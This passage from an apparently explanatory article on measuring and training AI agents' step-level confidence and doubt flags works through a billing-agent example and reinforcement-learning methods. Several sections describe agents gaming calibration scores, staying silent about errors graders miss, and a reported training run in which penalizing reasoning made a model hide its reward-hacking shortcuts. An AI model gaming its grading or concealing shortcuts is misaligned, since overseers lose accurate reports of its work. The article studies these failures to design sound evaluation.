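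| Six right steps at 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.015 |

The total is 2.34, which gives a Brier score of 0.234 over ten steps. The two wrong steps that the agent was sure of account for more than three quarters of that total.

To compute the AUROC, the checker compares each of the seven right steps with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The right step has higher confidence in six pairs, equal confidence in 13, and lower confidence in two. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 12.5/21, or 0.60.

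An agent that states 0.7 for every step gets a better Brier score without locating anything:

| Agent | Flag precision | Flag recall | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the ledger | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.234 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for every step, no flags | – | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Same flags, calibrated confidence | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.200 | 0.60 |

The last row explains the result. Half of the flagged steps and three quarters of the others were right, so calibrated confidence would be 0.5 and 0.75. With those values, the agent would score 0.200 and beat the constant-confidence agent. Its flags therefore improve its score by 0.010, but its overconfidence worsens it by 0.034. A company that looked only at the Brier score would choose the agent that can't identify doubtful steps, so it needs at least one measure of calibration and one of how well an agent locates those steps.

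Ten steps are too few to judge an agent, because one more catch would raise its recall from 1/3 to 2/3. A company would have to combine ledgers from many runs, including successful ones. It should also score the share of true accounts separately, because otherwise an agent could make up for a false report with well-placed flags.

### How an agent could game the score

An agent that flags all ten steps has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.46, while the agent in the ledger gets only 0.40, so F1 favors flagging everything here. Limiting the number of checks removes that advantage. If a reviewer can check only two steps, checking the two that the ledger agent flagged finds one wrong step. If all ten steps are flagged equally, the reviewer has to pick two at random, which finds 0.6 wrong steps on average.

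The limit should depend on how much work a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. Checking all ten steps instead of only the two flagged ones takes eight more checks and finds two more errors. If finding an error is worth more than four checks, the company should check every step, whatever the agent flags.

An agent can also score well by making vague claims, because no record can contradict "handled the tax rate". Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success state what it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. An evaluator can require these details in the ledger and count a vague or missing claim as unsupported. The same rule should apply to flags. Transluce instructs its judge to count a hedge only if it names the specific gap, so "I did not look up the old tax rate" would count but "some figures may need review" would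 not.

But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that confirmed only 23% of the numerical claims they tested. In their two samples, human annotators traced 57% and 72% of the remaining claims to a proper source. The ledger should therefore count unsupported claims separately from contradicted ones, and a person should review the important unsupported ones.

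The agent can also improve its scores by changing the size of its steps. If it records the drafting of the emails as eleven steps instead of one, it adds ten easy steps at 0.95 confidence. Its Brier score then falls from 0.234 to 0.118 and its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.64, although it has done the same work. If it merges the whole job into one flagged step, its flag precision and recall are both 1, but the flag doesn't show which part is wrong. To prevent both, the company can define the subgoals before the run and give each one the same weight, however many actions it takes. The software should also store each confidence when the agent completes the step, so the agent can't revise it after seeing later results.

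Yang and colleagues propose a test of whether such a score works. An evaluator takes one finished piece of work and writes an overstated report, a faithful report and an over-hedged report on it. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the faithful report should get full marks for reporting. In the billing ledger, the overstated report would lose marks for contradicted claims, and the over-hedged one would score lower on flag precision.

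## Training agents to place their doubt correctly

Developers can train an agent to state its doubts, but ordinary training does not reward it for doing so. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and in mathematics and programming the reward is often 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one.

Such a reward does not depend on the agent's confidence. A billing agent that guesses the tax rate correctly gets the same reward as one that looks it up. An agent that stops and flags the missing rate gets 0, the same as one that emails wrong totals to every customer. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this the hindsight trap, because training depends only on what happened, not on what the agent expected.

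Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training on outcomes alone causes overconfidence. A model's expected reward is the total probability it gives to right responses. They claim the best strategy is therefore to put all the probability on a single right response. On a similar but new question, the model will still put nearly all its probability on one response, which may be wrong.

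The claim about a single response is too strong, because a model that splits its probability among several correct responses gets the same reward. The argument is also about token probabilities, not the confidence a model states, and the two behaved differently in the experiments. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same problem, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Overconfidence in this table is the calibration error in the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy.

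| | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Stated confidence became less inflated, mainly because accuracy rose from 46% to 57%, but it almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. That loss doesn't always occur. When Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained the same model with GRPO, the AUROC of its stated confidence on mathematics rose from 0.644 to 0.775. Because outcome-only training doesn't reward accurate confidence, stated confidence can get better or worse, and overconfidence doesn't always increase.

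### What a scoring rule rewards

To give a model a reason to be honest about its confidence, developers can base a reward on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The model can't change the middle term by stating a different number, and the last term is smallest when c equals p. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

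Suppose the billing agent's tax rate has a 0.6 chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.760 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.638 |

The exaggerated number earns more in six cases out of ten, but it earns so much less in the other four that the honest number earns more on average. Some plausible rules reward exaggeration instead. If the reward were 1 minus the absolute difference between c and y, stating 0.60 would earn 0.52 on average and stating 0.95 would earn 0.59, so the agent would learn to exaggerate.

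The Brier reward also can't be the only reward, because an agent that deliberately fails and states 0 confidence earns the maximum of 1. A method called RLCR avoids this by adding a point for a right answer. An agent that has probability p of success and honestly reports it then has an expected reward of p² plus a constant, which rises with p.

In practice, RLCR can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If a model's correct responses tend to be its more confident ones, making them more likely also raises its average confidence, while a calibration reward lowers an overconfident model's confidence. Their derivation omits that better accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their remedy, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the answer tokens and the calibration reward only to the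 tokens that state the confidence.

DCPO had the best balance of accuracy and calibration in its original tests, but a newer comparison by Fan and colleagues supports only half of that result:

| | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Code, accuracy | Code, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (outcome only) | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

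DCPO kept its accuracy, but RLCR was better calibrated. DCPO's scoring rule may be part of the reason. It uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a weighted average of the attempt's result and the success rate of all attempts at the problem. If the two parts are weighted equally and the true chance of success is 0.6, the model scores best by stating 0.8.

All of these methods have the model write its confidence as text, and the numbers tend to cluster on a few values. On the code problems, the model trained with DCPO gave half of its answers the top value, so a checker couldn't rank the answers within that half. Fan and colleagues propose CREDO, which instead calculates confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens. This gave 932 usable thresholds on code, compared with DCPO's 10. But all of these tests are of single answers, and an agent needs a confidence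 value for each step.

### Labelling every step with the outcome

Hathidara extends the Brier reward to whole runs, in which the agent states at every step how likely the run is to succeed. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The agent makes six attempts at the same task.
2. Each attempt succeeds or fails, and every step in it gets that outcome as its label.
3. The Brier reward scores the confidence at each step against the label.
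4. The agent becomes more likely to repeat steps from attempts that did better than the group's average, and steps whose confidence scored better than average.

No one has to label individual steps, since the attempts that the training already requires supply the labels.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld and the simulated online shop WebShop. In a simpler version of the training, the model learned from recorded runs, one per task. The table shows how well different signals at each step predicted a run's outcome.

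| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Training made stated confidence more informative, but in two of the three environments it still predicted less well than step number and output length. Some of the gain remains when the effects of those two are removed. Training also damaged token entropy as a signal. It fell below chance on TextWorld and WebShop, so a company that trains stated confidence should retest its other signals afterwards.

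When the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, its ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward version. Most of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and an agent that always stated this figure would have had an ECE near zero. The first three steps of each run are a better test, because the step number doesn't help predict the outcome there. On these steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the right format raised it to 0.708. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

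One version of the reward added a small bonus for keeping confidence near the middle, to stop it from collapsing to 0 or 1. The bonus distorted an otherwise proper rule, so that when the true chance is 5.7%, the best number to state is about 18%. The trained agent's average was 16%.

### Can a falling forecast locate the trouble?

Labelling each step with the outcome of the whole run penalises an agent for accurately stating its confidence in that step. Step 1 of the billing job has a 0.98 chance of being right, but the run has only a 0.55 chance of succeeding. An agent that states 0.98 at this step scores 0.57 on average, while one that states 0.55 scores 0.75. A process reward model avoids this problem, but its step labels are expensive or noisy.

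A checker might still find the trouble by watching for sudden changes in the forecast. Suppose the agent makes perfect forecasts and states 0.56 after step 1. If it then finds the tax rate in the official schedule, the forecast jumps to 0.94, which correctly identifies step 2 as the step the run depended on. If it instead uses a remembered rate and has no sign of whether that rate is right, the forecast stays at 0.56, because it already included this risk and the agent has learned nothing new. The forecast falls only at step 4, when the test on the copy produces a warning.

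A sudden fall thus shows where bad news arrived, which may be well after the error, so a checker would have to search backwards from the fall. Rises are as informative as falls, because a calibrated forecast's possible rises and falls at each step, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out.

This use of the forecast requires the agent to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, which Hathidara's agents mostly couldn't do. On ALFWorld, the AUROC for comparing attempts at the same task and step was 0.633 before training and 0.607 to 0.685 after it, with no significant improvement for any version. On TextWorld, the AUROC improved over the first three steps but not over the full run. The experiments compared forecasts only with outcomes, so they don't show whether a fall in the forecast coincided with an error. On research tasks, an agent's changes of direction would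 also cause false alarms.

### Marking doubt during the reasoning

A model can also mark its doubt when it arises. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a confidence score at the end of the answer. For the final score, they used the same reward formula as RLCR. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

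For the other signal, they told a second model to write a special marker whenever it was uncertain about a fact, and trained it with these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

Under these rewards, a model with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of 3.5p with a marker and 7p − 2 without one, so adding a marker raises the expected reward only when p is below 0.57. The billing agent has a 0.60 chance of having the right tax rate, so its expected reward would be slightly higher without a marker. In general, if a marker subtracts k from the reward for a right answer and adds s to the reward for a wrong one, it raises the expected reward when p is below s / (s + k). A company that wants a marker on every step where p is below 0.90 has to make s nine times as large as k.

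Training reduced confident factual errors without a marker from 48.5% to 4.3% of all wrong answers on one test set. The improvement was smaller across six sets of questions, where the share of wrong answers without a marker fell from 62% to 41%. Both the marker and the final score helped the system decide when to search for more evidence. When the final score triggered searches, the system searched on 48.1% of questions and answered 41.6% correctly. When the marker triggered them, it searched on 61.4% and answered 40.9% correctly. An untrained model that searched every time answered 28.4% correctly.

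The marker appears to locate doubt better than a final score, but its reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A marker in the first sentence therefore gets the same reward as one beside the doubtful fact. After training, the first markers were spread throughout the responses, which suggests that the model didn't put them all in one place. The study doesn't show that they fell on the wrong steps. Guo and colleagues tested only factual questions, and they expect that agents may need different markers for different failures. A billing agent might use one for a missing fact and another for a missing approval.

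### Learning more from surprises

*Prospective Hindsight* changes how much the agent learns from each attempt without changing the reward. After the agent acts but before it gets feedback, the same model predicts success or failure, or reports that it is uncertain. If a definite prediction turns out wrong, that attempt counts more in training, by default twice as much. In long tasks, a language model judges each turn by what happened next, so each prediction is about one turn rather than the whole run.

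The method appeared to help on science questions. Late in ordinary training, 34.2% of the answers the model expected to be right were wrong. With the extra weight, this fell to between 20.9% and 24.9%, depending on the size of the weight. But giving the extra weight to every failure, regardless of the prediction, reduced the share to 25.0%, so most of the benefit came from learning more from failures. On tool-use questions, giving extra weight to randomly chosen attempts did about as well as two of the three versions of the method.

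In conversations of several turns, the main error was underconfidence. Overconfident failures made up only 4% to 5% of turns, while successes that the model had expected to fail made up 14% to 35%. Training such an agent only to be more doubtful would make it worse. With the largest weight, the share of expected successes that failed dropped to 2.5%, the lowest figure for that form of training, but Zhang and colleagues found that the model had moved towards predicting failure almost every time.

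The methods differ in what the agent states and what training compares it with:

| Method | The agent states | Training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hathidara | Chance that the run will succeed, at every step | Outcome of the run |
| Final score (Guo and colleagues) | Chance that the answer is right | The answer |
| Marker (Guo and colleagues) | A marker during reasoning | The answer |
| *Prospective Hindsight* | Success, failure or uncertain, at every turn | Verdict on that turn |

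Only the last method uses a separate result for each turn, and its prediction is too coarse to give a step confidence.

### Rewards that teach silence

A penalty meant to improve an agent's behaviour can instead teach it to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (gaming the grading instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

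During training, discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of actual shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made it mention them less.

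Flags can have the same problem. If an agent loses reward whenever it admits that it didn't check the tax rate, it can recover the reward by checking the rate or by leaving out the admission, and leaving it out takes less work. Training should therefore apply the same penalty for not checking the rate whether or not the agent flags it, and a further penalty for hiding it. Flags still need some penalty of their own, or the agent will flag everything, but it has to be small compared with the penalty for a silent error.

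That penalty works only if someone finds the error. Under the marker rewards above, an agent that knows its answer is wrong gets a higher reward on average by staying silent if the grader catches fewer than 43% of wrong answers. A Brier reward has the same weakness. If 40 of 100 tax rates are wrong and the grader catches only ten of them, the agent maximizes its reward by stating 0.90 confidence in each rate, even though only 60% are right. In both cases, the agent learns to doubt what the grader can catch, and the grader may miss errors caused by an outdated tax table.

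Developers can reduce this risk by planting gaps in some training tasks, so they know which steps the agent should flag. They can also score the flags in the agent's report and leave its reasoning out of the reward. However, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* warns that penalizing only the final output can still change what a model writes in its reasoning. A billing company that trains its agent this way should hold some planted gaps out of training and check whether the agent still mentions them in both its reasoning and its report.
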